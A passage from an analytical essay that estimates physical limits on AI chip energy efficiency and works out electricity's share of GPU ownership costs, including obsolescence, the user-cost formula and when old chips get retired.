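| Wire length (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the smallest plausible transistor spacing, or the spacing projected for 2037 |
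| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | An optimistic floor, or the industry's own projection |

The range for N starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors, a tenth of them switching at a time. Real chips contain much more circuitry. Ho and his coauthors estimated that the H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2022, has around ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the multiplier alone would need. The top of the range allows for this overhead.

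At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which gives about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. (A geometric midpoint is as many times above the low end of a range as it is below the high end.) Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from its range thousands of times and calculates the result each time. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about half the midpoint figure, because in any one draw the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total.

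To compare this limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The 16-bit limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². They summarize the wide spread around this estimate as 50 to 1,000 times.

Much of that gain depends on improvements that the industry does not expect. In the roadmap that Ho and his coauthors used, wire capacitance stays constant for 15 years, voltage falls only to 0.6 volts and transistor spacing shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. With those three values and a mid-range value of 300 switches per operation, the formula gives an efficiency only about 11 times that of the H100. The remaining factor of nearly 20 has to come from much shorter wires, better insulation around them and voltages well below the 0.5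 volts that Dally considers practical.

Cannell and Epoch disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. The model gives a roughly tenfold gain if chips follow the current roadmap, and a 200-fold gain if engineers also solve some problems they have been unable to solve for two decades.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also puts the room for improvement within the current paradigm at about a factor of 100. That figure is Epoch's 200 rounded down, so it adds no independent support.

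Forethought calculated its larger number itself. It assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, since two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, with a little extra for intermediate steps. At the Landauer limit, a chip could then perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times as many as the 10¹³ that Forethought takes as today's best. The calculation allows no energy for reliability, speed or wires, and ordinary multipliers erase far more than ten bits per operation. The result is a reasonable upper limit on the efficiency of machines that erase bits, but it is little guide to what a chip factory could produce.

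### Designs outside the estimates

Epoch's model leaves out optical connections, computing inside memory and reversible computing. Any of these could in principle exceed its limit, and people have built versions of each, though mostly on a small scale.

Cannell cites a commercial optical link that uses 5 picojoules per bit, almost regardless of distance. A wire that uses 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter reaches that figure at 5 centimeters, which is more than the width of a chip. Optical links can therefore save energy between chips. Light's wavelength is about a thousand times too large for the shortest connections within a chip, and Byrnes knew of no plan to replace most of them with optical ones.

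In-memory chips have progressed further. Belshaw's blog *Open Thinkering* describes a chip, first presented in *Science* in 2023, that used about 25 times less energy than a comparable GPU on vision and language tasks. That GPU was made with similar manufacturing methods, so the advantage over the newest GPUs may be smaller.

Reversible computers are the furthest from use. To avoid erasing bits, they must keep or undo every intermediate result, and errors accumulate because the machine does not erase them at each step. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, noted that people can build very specialized devices that come close to the Landauer limit, as the experiments that test it do. This does not show that a useful computer could come as close. David Wolpert, who works on the thermodynamics of computation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation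 with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that statistical physicists mostly ignore logically reversible computing because they think it will never become practical.

### How long the gains would last

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has recently improved by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gave roughly the same rate in 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of machine-learning GPUs found a doubling time of three years, or 26% a year. The table shows how long each estimated remaining gain would take at both rates.

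| Remaining gain | Source of the estimate | Years at 40% a year | Years at 26% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Cavin's figures in *Brain Efficiency* | 3 | 5 |
| 10 times | Cannell's low end | 7 | 10 |
| 100 times | Cannell's high end | 14 | 20 |
| 200 times | Ho and colleagues | 16 | 23 |
| 3 million times | Forethought, at the Landauer limit | 44 | 65 |

Cannell measures gains from the GPUs of 2021, and Epoch measures them from the H100. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach a tenfold gain by about 2028 and a 200-fold gain by about 2038. From the same baseline, an estimated limit 20 times higher would take only about nine more years to reach at that rate. Progress would probably slow before chips reached the limit, since each further cut in voltage or wire length is harder than the last.

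The energy efficiency of AI services has improved much faster than that of chips. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If chips improve by only 40% a year, most of that drop must come from elsewhere, such as better software and fuller use of each chip.

Dally estimates a 1,250-fold gain between 2012 and 2024, or about 80% a year. Epoch's rate of 40% a year would give a 57-fold gain over the same period. The gap is a factor of about 22, roughly what one would expect from moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers. That move cuts a chip's energy per operation 8-fold if energy is proportional to the number of bits, and 64-fold if it is proportional to the square of that number.

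Epoch AI found a similar split in chip speed. Raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, and matrix units and smaller number formats added to that.

Chip makers cannot repeat this gain for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reduce each number to a single bit. Before then, a model may need more operations or parameters to make up for the lost precision, which would offset part of the saving. Cannell expected the industry to settle at about 4 bits.

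### The forecast for 2028

In another LessWrong discussion, around the end of 2021, Cannell gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would perform about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would perform about 100 times as many. He expected a factor of 2 from better manufacturing and a factor of 5 from better matrix units for low-precision numbers.

NVIDIA's published specifications allow a rough check. The A100, the leading AI chip when he wrote, performs about 0.8 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹² at its maximum power. Efficiency at 16 bits therefore rose 2.3-fold in five years, or less than 20% a year, well below Epoch's trend. NVIDIA put much of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic instead, and Blackwell Ultra performs six times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

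The result is very different if we count 4-bit operations. Rubin, the 2026 chip, performs about 35 × 10¹⁵ of these per second in training at 2,300 watts, or 1.5 × 10¹³ per joule. That is nearly 20 times the A100's efficiency with 16-bit numbers, so by this measure Cannell's tenfold gain arrived two years early. But the A100 could also do 4-bit arithmetic on whole numbers, at about 3 × 10¹² operations per joule. Rubin is about 5 times as efficient as that, and two more years of 40% annual growth would bring the gain to about 10 times.

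Cannell was right that most of the improvement would come from low-precision matrix units, but a hundredfold gain by 2028 looks out of reach by any of these measures. The slow progress at 16 bits is a stronger reason to doubt another 200-fold gain. It suggests that the 40% trend may depend more than it appears to on moving to smaller number formats, which can't shrink much further.

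## What an hour of GPU time costs and how much of it is energy

Better chips use less electricity per calculation, but their owners also pay for the chips, the equipment around them and the building that houses them. To compare these costs, analysts spread them over the hours a chip will run, which gives a cost per GPU-hour.

In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel put the cost of an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip and data center industries. He said that doubling the price of power would raise the cost to $1.50, so electricity would account for ten cents of the original $1.40, or about 7%. But later in the interview he described energy as 10 to 15% of the cost.

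### The parts of a GPU-hour

H100s usually come in servers of eight. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of a server at about $190,000, or $250,000 with networking, storage and other equipment. If the equipment is worth nothing after five years (43,800 hours), as Patel also assumes for his $1.40 figure, the server costs 54 cents per GPU-hour and the other equipment 17 cents.

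For the building, the trade site Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley assumes an infrastructure cost of $660 million for a 100-megawatt data center, spread over ten years. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a vendor's estimate for small operators, gives figures for spare parts, on-site staff and insurance. The table also includes interest at an assumed 10% a year.

| Part | Cents per GPU-hour | Basis |
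|---|---|---|
| Server, including the GPU | 54 | $190,000 for eight GPUs |
| Networking, storage and other equipment | 17 | $60,000 per server |
| Interest | 23 | Five-year loan for the equipment at 10% |
| Spare parts | 14 | CloudRift |
| Building, with its power and cooling equipment | 13 | $6.6 million per megawatt over ten years |
| Electricity | 10 | 1.4 kilowatts at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour |
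| On-site staff and insurance | 6 | CloudRift |
| Total | 137 | |

The total of $1.37 is close to Patel's figure, but partly by luck, because the parts come from different years and kinds of operator, and the table leaves out interest on the building. Still, the server alone costs more than five times as much as the electricity, so moderate errors in the other parts would not make electricity a leading cost.

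*GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) gives an older but similar breakdown. It puts the monthly cost of an H100 server at $7,025 for capital and $1,871 for hosting, which includes both space and electricity, so hosting made up 21% of the total. For an ordinary server without GPUs, capital was $301 and hosting was $220, or 42% of the total. A GPU server uses far more power than an ordinary one, but the difference in price is even greater, largely because of NVIDIA's profit margins.

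Borrowing also adds substantially to the cost of a GPU-hour. The 2023 figures assume debt at 13%. If the loan ran for five years, $7,025 a month would pay off about $309,000, and interest would come to 32 cents per GPU-hour, as much as the whole hosting bill. A loan of that size would be about right, since Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, priced a complete cluster at $283,000 to $318,000 per server, not counting storage.

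### How much electricity a GPU uses

The H100 draws up to 700 watts. *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) adds about 575 watts for each GPU's share of the processors, memory and network cards in its server. Storage and switches elsewhere in the data center bring the total to 1,389 watts. The paper assumes that the equipment draws 80% of this on average, and that cooling and electrical losses add 25%. These adjustments cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so each GPU accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts on average, including its share of the other equipment, cooling and electrical losses.

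At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 9.7 cents an hour, or 6.9% of $1.40. This matches the ten cents that Patel said doubling the power price would add. But both figures come from SemiAnalysis, so the match only shows that the firm's numbers are consistent with each other.

Epoch AI provides a partly independent check, based largely on NVIDIA's specifications for a newer system. It estimates that a data center at peak load draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone, or 1.7 kilowatts for each 700-watt GPU. The SemiAnalysis figures also give 1.7 kilowatts if the equipment runs at full load instead of 80%.

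Many public figures on GPU costs come from SemiAnalysis. Patel said that about 60% of its business comes from the industry, including AI labs, cloud companies and chip makers, and 40% from hedge funds. Many of these customers gain if investors believe that data centers are profitable, but others buy chips or bet on share prices and would lose money if the figures were wrong. The firm sells the detailed model behind its estimates, the *AI Cloud TCO Model*, so people who don't pay for it can check the estimates only with calculations like these.

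### Why Patel also said 10 to 15%

Patel didn't explain the higher figure. He gave it while discussing data centers in space, whose main attraction is nearly free solar power, and he may have been speaking loosely. But several reasonable changes to the calculation would also produce it.

One way to estimate the energy share is to assume that the GPUs run at close to full power all year. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would use 1.59 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year, an average of 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. At their price of 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $123.9 million a year, or 14 cents per GPU-hour, which is 10% of $1.40.

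The largest companies can own an H100 for less than $1.40 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost at $1.17 as of July 2026. Electricity at 14 cents an hour is 12% of that.

Another possibility is that Patel counted the power equipment. In the table above, the building and its power and cooling equipment cost 13 cents an hour. Adding all of this to the electricity brings the share to about 16%, so adding only the power equipment could easily give 10 to 15%. A company that generates its own electricity must also pay for the generators. Patel said that a power plant could cost $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500 and add only a few cents to the cost of a GPU-hour. At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $2,800, or about 2 cents an hour over 15 years, before interest.

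The broadest measure of energy's share would count the whole hosting bill. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros estimate that when a company rents space in someone else's data center, power accounts for roughly 90% of the cost and floor space for 10%. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that at such rates the hosting bill is 18 to 26% of the total cost of NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack. Counting that whole bill as energy gives about three times the share that counting only electricity does.

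### Newer chips and other estimates

Electricity makes up about the same share of the hourly cost for the next generation of chips. NVIDIA's GB200 draws 1,200 watts, 1.7 times as much as the H100, and Patel and Nishball estimated in 2025 that its equipment costs 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. Wing VC's estimate of the electricity bill implies that each GPU uses about 2.3 kilowatts, including cooling. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 16 cents an hour, or 9% of the $1.86 that SemiAnalysis gives as a large company's hourly cost of owning one. The same calculation for an H100, at $1.17 an hour, gives 8%.

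Other studies report lower shares because they divide the cost of energy by a larger total. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up 2 to 6% of the cost of developing frontier models such as GPT-4. Their total included researchers' pay, which is not part of the cost of a GPU-hour.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, models a 100-megawatt data center. In the United States, electricity came to less than 5% of annual revenue under the paper's main assumptions, and the paper puts it generally below 10%. It also cites an estimate by New Street Research, an investment research firm, that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the data center spends on electricity. The H100 table gives about the same ratio, with 71 cents of equipment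 to 10 cents of electricity.

### A gigawatt for a year

AI developers often rent compute by the gigawatt. In the 2026 interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the price as $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt-year, and Dylan Patel used roughly $10 billion. H100 rental prices give a similar figure. A gigawatt supports about 720,000 H100s at 1,389 watts each, and renting them for a year at $2 an hour each costs $12.6 billion.

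Dylan Patel's gigawatt figures count only the computing equipment. If one gigawatt of equipment averages 80% of its maximum draw, and cooling and losses add 25%, the site uses an average of one gigawatt, or 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $613 million a year, or $767 million if the equipment runs at full load all year. Electricity is therefore about 5 to 8% of the rental price.

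That price includes the owner's profit. If the profit is 30% of the price, the owner's costs are $7 to $9.1 billion, and electricity is about 7 to 11% of them. Morgan Stanley's model gives a total of $807 million for 100 megawatts of GB200s, which must be an annual figure because the chips alone can cost more than $2 billion. That is about $8.1 billion per gigawatt, and the $613 million for electricity is 8% of it.

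### Electricity prices, idle time and profit

Electricity prices vary much more between countries than chip prices do. In the table, only the electricity price changes, and the H100's other costs stay at $1.30 an hour. The Japanese and British prices come from *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, and the American average is a government figure quoted by Wing VC.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Example | Cost of an H100-hour | Energy share |
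|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | A good contract where power is cheap | $1.37 | 5% |
| 7 cents | The price used above | $1.40 | 7% |
| 9.2 cents | US industrial average, June 2026 | $1.43 | 9% |
| 15.2 cents | Japanese industry, 2022 | $1.51 | 14% |
| 23.5 cents | British industry, 2022 | $1.63 | 20% |

The British operator pays about two and a half times as much for power as the average American one, but its total costs are only 14% higher. Electricity would have to cost about 94 cents per kilowatt-hour to make up half the total.

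Idle time reduces energy's share of the cost but makes useful work more expensive. If a GPU is busy only half the time, the $1.30 of other costs becomes $2.60 per useful hour. Electricity adds between 10 and 19 cents, depending on how much power the machine draws while idle, so energy makes up between 4 and 7% of the total. Being idle half the time therefore adds at least $1.30 to the cost of each useful hour, compared with ten cents from doubling the price of power.

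Hashrate Index, which covers the mining industry, estimates that cheap electricity adds only three or four percentage points to the profit margin of Bitcoin miners who move into AI. The estimate is plausible, since a miner who pays 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour than a rival saves about 7 cents per GPU-hour, or 3.5% of a $2 rental.

For customers, the energy share also depends on the seller's profit. An H100 that costs its owner $1.40 an hour and rents for $2 earns a margin of 30%, although Patel put it at about 35%. Electricity is 7% of the owner's cost but 5% of what the customer pays. When GPUs are scarce, rental prices rise and electricity's share of them falls further. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* reports that one-year H100 rentals rose from about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 to $2.65 a year later, which would have cut the share from 5% to less than 4% if the electricity bill stayed the same.

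The gap can be much wider for short rentals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the lowest advertised price for renting a GB200 on demand was $10.50 an hour in May 2026. The GB200 uses 16 cents of electricity an hour, which is less than 2% of that price but 9% of a large owner's cost. Buyers with long contracts pay much less than on-demand customers, so electricity's typical share is between these two figures.

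### The figures in the 2022 exchange

Cannell had already given cost figures when Kokotajlo guessed that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of compute. Cannell estimated power and cooling at $2,000 a year, assuming one kilowatt for each AI, with 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 brain-sized AIs on about one megawatt. From prices on an online GPU marketplace, he estimated that rental would cost about $5,000 a year, including power. Enterprise GPUs, which are made for data centers, would cost at least four times as much, or about $20,000 a year.

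Power and cooling would then be 40% of the price of the cheaper rental and 10% of the price of the enterprise one. Cannell used the same power figure for both, so the percentages differ only because the rental prices do.

Cannell's figure of $2,000 a year is high for one kilowatt. One kilowatt used continuously for a year is 8,760 kilowatt-hours, so his figure implies a price of about 23 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what British industry paid in 2022. At 7 cents, the bill would be $613. Cannell does not seem to have believed that electricity was so expensive, because elsewhere in the thread he priced 100 megawatts at $5,000 an hour, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, one kilowatt costs $438 a year.

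Cannell didn't show his working, but he probably included the cost of the cooling and power equipment. The 2023 hosting figure supports this explanation. At $1,871 a month for a server that needs about 11 kilowatts, hosting costs about $2,000 a year per kilowatt, which pays for the building and its equipment as well as the electricity. His number was therefore reasonable for hosting but about three times too high for electricity alone.

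If electricity costs $613 rather than $2,000, its share falls to 12% of the $5,000 rental and 3% of the $20,000 one. The 12% figure may be too low, because people who rent out consumer GPUs from home often pay household rates for power. Kokotajlo's guess of less than a tenth was right in 2022 for the enterprise GPUs that AI companies use, and is still about right at American electricity prices.

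## Why slower chip progress raises energy's share of cost

Electricity is about a tenth or less of the cost of running an AI chip today. Cannell expected that share to grow as slower progress let chips hold their value longer. Economists' standard formula for the yearly cost of using a machine shows how large this effect could be.

### What a year's rent has to cover

Wilson, in *User Cost*, an encyclopedia entry, explains the idea with a leased car. The rent has to pay the owner for wear, for the fall in the car's market price, and for the interest the owner could have earned by selling the car and investing the money. A company that owns its machines bears the same costs, although nobody sends it a bill for them. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson derived a formula for this "user cost" in the 1960s. A simple version for a GPU is:

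Yearly cost = P(r + d + g) + E

P is the chip's purchase price and r is the interest rate. The breakdown rate, d, is the share of the chip's value that its owner loses to failures and repairs each year. The obsolescence rate, g, is the share the owner loses each year because newer chips offer the same computation for less money. E is the year's electricity bill.

Suppose a GPU costs $35,000. Over a year, its owner gives up $3,500 in interest (10%), loses $1,750 to breakdowns (5%) and $10,500 to obsolescence (30%), and pays $860 for electricity, for a total of $16,610. If GPUs rented for $14,000 a year, nobody would buy new ones to rent out, and rents would rise as demand grew or old chips failed. If they rented for $20,000, more companies would buy GPUs and compete for customers until the extra profit disappeared. In a competitive market, the rent therefore settles near $16,610.

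The full formula also includes corporate tax. *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior* (Jorgenson and Siebert, 1968) shows how tax rates and depreciation allowances change the cost of capital. Tax would usually make energy's share slightly smaller, because a company can deduct its electricity bill at once but often has to deduct the price of a machine over several years.

Cannell's argument depends on computers losing value mainly through obsolescence, and older studies found that they did. In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (2004), Geske, Ramey and Shapiro compared new and used prices for 1,170 models of personal computer. A computer lost two-thirds of its value within two years, although it could still do everything it did when new. Almost none of the loss came from aging. Most came from the falling price of equivalent new computers, and most of the rest came from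 old machines falling behind new software and networks. The g in the formula covers both of these causes. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro concluded that slower technological progress would reduce depreciation, which is the first step in Cannell's reasoning.

### The effect of slower obsolescence

The table repeats the calculation for slower progress, with everything else unchanged.

| Obsolescence per year | Interest | Breakdown | Obsolescence cost | Electricity | Total | Energy share |
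|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3,500 | $1,750 | $10,500 | $860 | $16,610 | 5% |
| 10% | $3,500 | $1,750 | $3,500 | $860 | $9,610 | 9% |
| 0% | $3,500 | $1,750 | $0 | $860 | $6,110 | 14% |

Cannell was right that slower chip progress raises energy's share of cost. If progress stopped, the share would nearly triple, because the electricity bill would stay the same while the total cost fell by more than 60%. But energy would still be only 14% of the total, since the owner would still have to pay interest and replace broken equipment.

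With no obsolescence, electricity would make up half the cost if it equaled the $5,250 that interest and breakdown cost each year. That would take an electricity price about six times as high, or roughly 43 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity would also reach half the cost if the price of an installed GPU fell to about $5,700, or if interest and breakdown together fell below 2.5% a year. Few companies can borrow that cheaply, even before paying for repairs.

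The $860 bill is for an H100 that uses 1.4 kilowatts on average, with power at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The $35,000 is a round figure for the GPU and its share of the server, network and storage. SemiAnalysis's figures for the same equipment come to about $31,000, and *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses $40,000. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) reports that the economist William Nordhaus also assumed a 10% interest rate in his long-run estimates of the cost of computing.

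The breakdown rate is harder to choose. GPUs themselves seldom need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied a university supercomputer for two and a half years and found serious memory faults in fewer than 1% of its 848 older GPUs. Zeoli calculates from replacement records for the same machine that 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s needed replacing each year. He adds that a commonly quoted failure rate of 9% comes from misreading Meta's data, which counted interruptions to a training run, and that most of these required only a restart.

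But GPUs are only part of the equipment. CloudRift's estimate for spare parts, 14 cents per GPU-hour, comes to 3.5% a year of $35,000. Large jobs also need spare machines, because one failure can stop all the others. Cui and colleagues estimated the extra capacity needed at 5 to 20%. A total of 5% is therefore reasonable. At a rate of only 1%, energy's share would reach 18% if progress stopped.

The table leaves out the building, on-site staff and insurance, which came to 19 cents per GPU-hour in the breakdown of H100 costs. Adding them lowers energy's share of cost with no obsolescence from 14% to 11%.

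Newer machines give almost the same result. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that installing one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks costs about $4.5 million, or $62,500 per GPU. At 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, electricity costs $1,410 a year, which is 5% of the yearly cost when obsolescence is 30% and 13% when it is zero. Even all operating costs together, which the paper estimates at $190,000 a year per rack, would be only 22% of the total if progress stopped.

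### When to switch off an old chip

A company that owns a chip gains by running it as long as the chip's rent is higher than its running cost, regardless of the purchase price. Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* uses this rule to explain why companies discard computers that still work.

If competition from newer chips lowers an old chip's rent at a steady rate g, its rent after t years is the initial rent multiplied by e^(−gt). The owner switches it off when this equals the running cost. If electricity is the only running cost and makes up 7% of the initial rent, then:

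e^(−gt) = 0.07, so t = ln(1/0.07)/g ≈ 2.66/g

The chip's economic life is about 9 years at g = 30% and 27 years at g = 10%. (These are continuous rates. A rate of 30% lowers the rent by about 26% over a full year.)

Whelan also calculated how expected retirement affects the price. As the rent approaches the running cost, the remaining profit shrinks much faster than the rent. With the figures above and g = 30%, a GPU loses 29% of its value in its first year and 57% in its eighth. Including this effect changes the energy shares in the table by at most half a percentage point.

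Used GPU prices show this pattern. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on second-hand hardware, found that V100s and A100s lost value faster as they aged. By March 2026 the A100, nearly six years old, had lost 84% of its launch price. The V100, about two years older, had lost 99.4% and was selling for $60. Faster progress in recent years could also have sped up the decline.

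The rule depends heavily on what counts as a running cost. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about 40 cents an hour to keep in service, with 5 cents for power and the rest for data center space. It rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, and its rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. If the rent kept falling at that rate from the middle of the range, it would reach 40 cents in about six years, when the chip was twelve years old. An owner with no other use for the space would need to cover only the electricity, and could keep the chip running for 16 more years instead of six.

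Patel and Nishball's 2023 breakdown put hosting at 21% of a GPU server's cost. If removing the server saved the owner that whole amount, its economic life would be 1.56/g, or about 5 years at g = 30% and 16 at g = 10%. Cloud companies have retired GPUs after seven to nine years. According to Zeoli, Google closed its last P100 service after nine years and Microsoft closed its V100 service after eight, neither because the chips had stopped working. Those ages fit obsolescence of about 30% a year if removing a server saves only electricity, or about 20% if it saves all hosting costs, so retirement ages alone are weak evidence of how fast chips are becoming obsolete.

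Chips may never reach very long economic lives. If 5% of chips failed beyond repair each year, about 64% would survive for 9 years but only 26% for 27 years. At a failure rate of 1%, three-quarters would last 27 years, but no data center GPU has been in use for nearly that long, and failures may become more common with age. Losing software support can also end a chip's useful life. NVIDIA dropped the V100's design from its main programming software after eight years.

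The retirement rule also assumes that newer chips use less energy per calculation. If new chips were cheaper but no more efficient, their owners would use as much electricity per calculation as owners of old chips and would also need to recover the purchase price. They could not charge less than an old chip's running cost for long, so owners of old chips could keep using them until they broke. This could happen if efficiency reached a physical limit while manufacturing costs kept falling.

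### New chips and whole fleets

The energy shares of 5, 9 and 14% are for a new chip. As the chip ages, its rent falls but its electricity bill doesn't. At 30% obsolescence, energy's share of the rent grows from 5% to more than 20% after five years, and reaches 100% when the owner switches the chip off. A company's overall energy share therefore depends on the ages of its chips.

The table applies the same assumptions to whole fleets, with owners keeping every working chip until its rent no longer covers its electricity.

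| Obsolescence per year | New chip | Fleet growing 50% a year | Fleet of constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

For a fleet of constant size, slower chip progress raises energy's share of cost somewhat, but a complete halt returns the share to its original level. When progress is fast, the fleet contains many old chips that earn little more than the cost of their electricity. If progress stops, old chips earn as much as new ones, so electricity is a smaller part of their rent.

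Cannell's argument is therefore strongest for new chips and fast-growing fleets. Today's fleet fits that description. Zeoli calculates that at 50% annual growth, 61% of installed GPUs are at most two years old. Slower chip progress might also slow the fleet's growth. The average chip would then be older, which would also raise energy's share of cost.

### Competition, demand and electricity prices

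The formula gives a competitive rent, but rents can stay above cost for years when GPUs are scarce. They also depend on bargaining. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues in *The Second Contract*, an investor's note, that companies rarely move installed racks, so the price of a renewed contract depends on each side's alternatives. The owner might otherwise leave the rack switched off, and the customer might build its own capacity. Given those alternatives, the rent can settle anywhere between the least the owner would accept and the most the customer would pay.

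Strong demand can also make chips hold their value while progress continues. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the GPU rental company CoreWeave has leased out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. CoreWeave's chief executive said that older chips were renting for at least as much as they had years earlier. That looks like the slow depreciation Cannell predicted, but if slower obsolescence had made compute cheaper to provide, the rental price would have fallen, and it did not. Because the price was higher, electricity made up a smaller share of it. The example would support Cannell's argument only if the chips had held their value because their successors were not much better.

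The calculation also assumes a constant electricity price. If that price doubled, energy's share of the cost of a new GPU would rise from 5% to 10% at g = 30%, and from 14% to 25% with no obsolescence. The doubling would also shorten a chip's economic life by 0.69/g years, or about 2 years at g = 30% and 7 years at g = 10%.

Companies in a hurry may pay far more than double for electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compared grid connections with power plants built for a single data center. In West Texas, the cheapest solar and battery system in the study supplied electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power in Houston cost 5.5 cents. But developers could build such a system in two years, and a grid connection took up to five. When the total cost included the value of computing lost while GPUs had no power,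 solar and batteries were the cheapest option in 85% of US locations.

At 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, the GPU's yearly electricity bill is about $3,300. Energy's share of cost is then 17% at 30% obsolescence and 39% with none. Electricity could become a leading cost if chip progress stopped and power were that expensive. Most of the increase would come from the price of power, because a complete halt in progress raises the share to only 14% at today's prices.

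### How a power shortage can retire chips early

The retirement rule assumes that a company can power a new chip without removing an old one. If its grid connection is full, the old chip takes up capacity that a better chip could use. The company may then gain by replacing the old chip even if it still earns much more than its electricity costs.

GPU capacity can be worth many times the price of the electricity needed to run it. Newkirk and colleagues value an idle H100 at its rental price of $2.40 an hour. Running it takes 1.4 kilowatts, so a company that already owned the GPU would pay up to $1.71 per kilowatt-hour, about 24 times the usual 7 cents. A company that still had to buy the GPU would pay up to about 43 cents, because interest, breakdown and obsolescence would cost it $1.80 an hour.

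For each kilowatt a new GPU uses, those three costs come to $1.28 an hour and electricity adds 7 cents, so the competitive rent is $1.35. An old GPU that does a fifth as much work with the same kilowatt earns 27 cents an hour. That is almost four times its electricity cost, so an owner with power to spare keeps it running.

Suppose a power shortage raises the price of computing by 25%. The old GPU earns 34 cents per kilowatt and leaves 27 cents after electricity. A new one would earn $1.69 and leave 34 cents after all its costs, including the purchase price. The owner therefore gains by replacing the old GPU, even though it earns nearly five times what its electricity costs. The price of electricity doesn't affect the choice, because either chip would use the same kilowatt.

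The table shows how much the price of computing would have to rise before replacement paid off. The ages assume efficiency improves by 40% a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend.

| Efficiency of the new chip compared with the old | Age of the old chip | Price rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 90% |
| 3 times | 3 years | 42% |
| 5 times | 5 years | 19% |
| 10 times | 7 years | 5% |
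| 19 times | 9 years | None |

Without a shortage, the owner retires the chip after about 9 years, as before. A price rise of 19% cuts that to about 5.

Some operators already plan around a fixed power supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, where the main aim of power planning was to fit in as much computing capacity as possible. Chip makers also use limited power as a reason to buy replacements. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as much output per megawatt from Rubin as from Blackwell on one language model. This is a vendor's best case, but even half that gain would make replacement attractive if prices rose only modestly.

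Saving energy can also be a reason to replace chips early when power is not scarce. *CEO-DC* (2025), a paper on planning data center purchases, cites a recommendation to replace GPUs every two years if they run language models, on the grounds that GPU energy efficiency doubles every three years.

Retiring chips early weakens Cannell's argument because it leaves less time to recover each chip's price and removes the chips whose rent goes mostly to electricity. In the constant-size fleet with 30% obsolescence, replacing every chip after about five years would cut energy's share of cost from 14% to about 8%.

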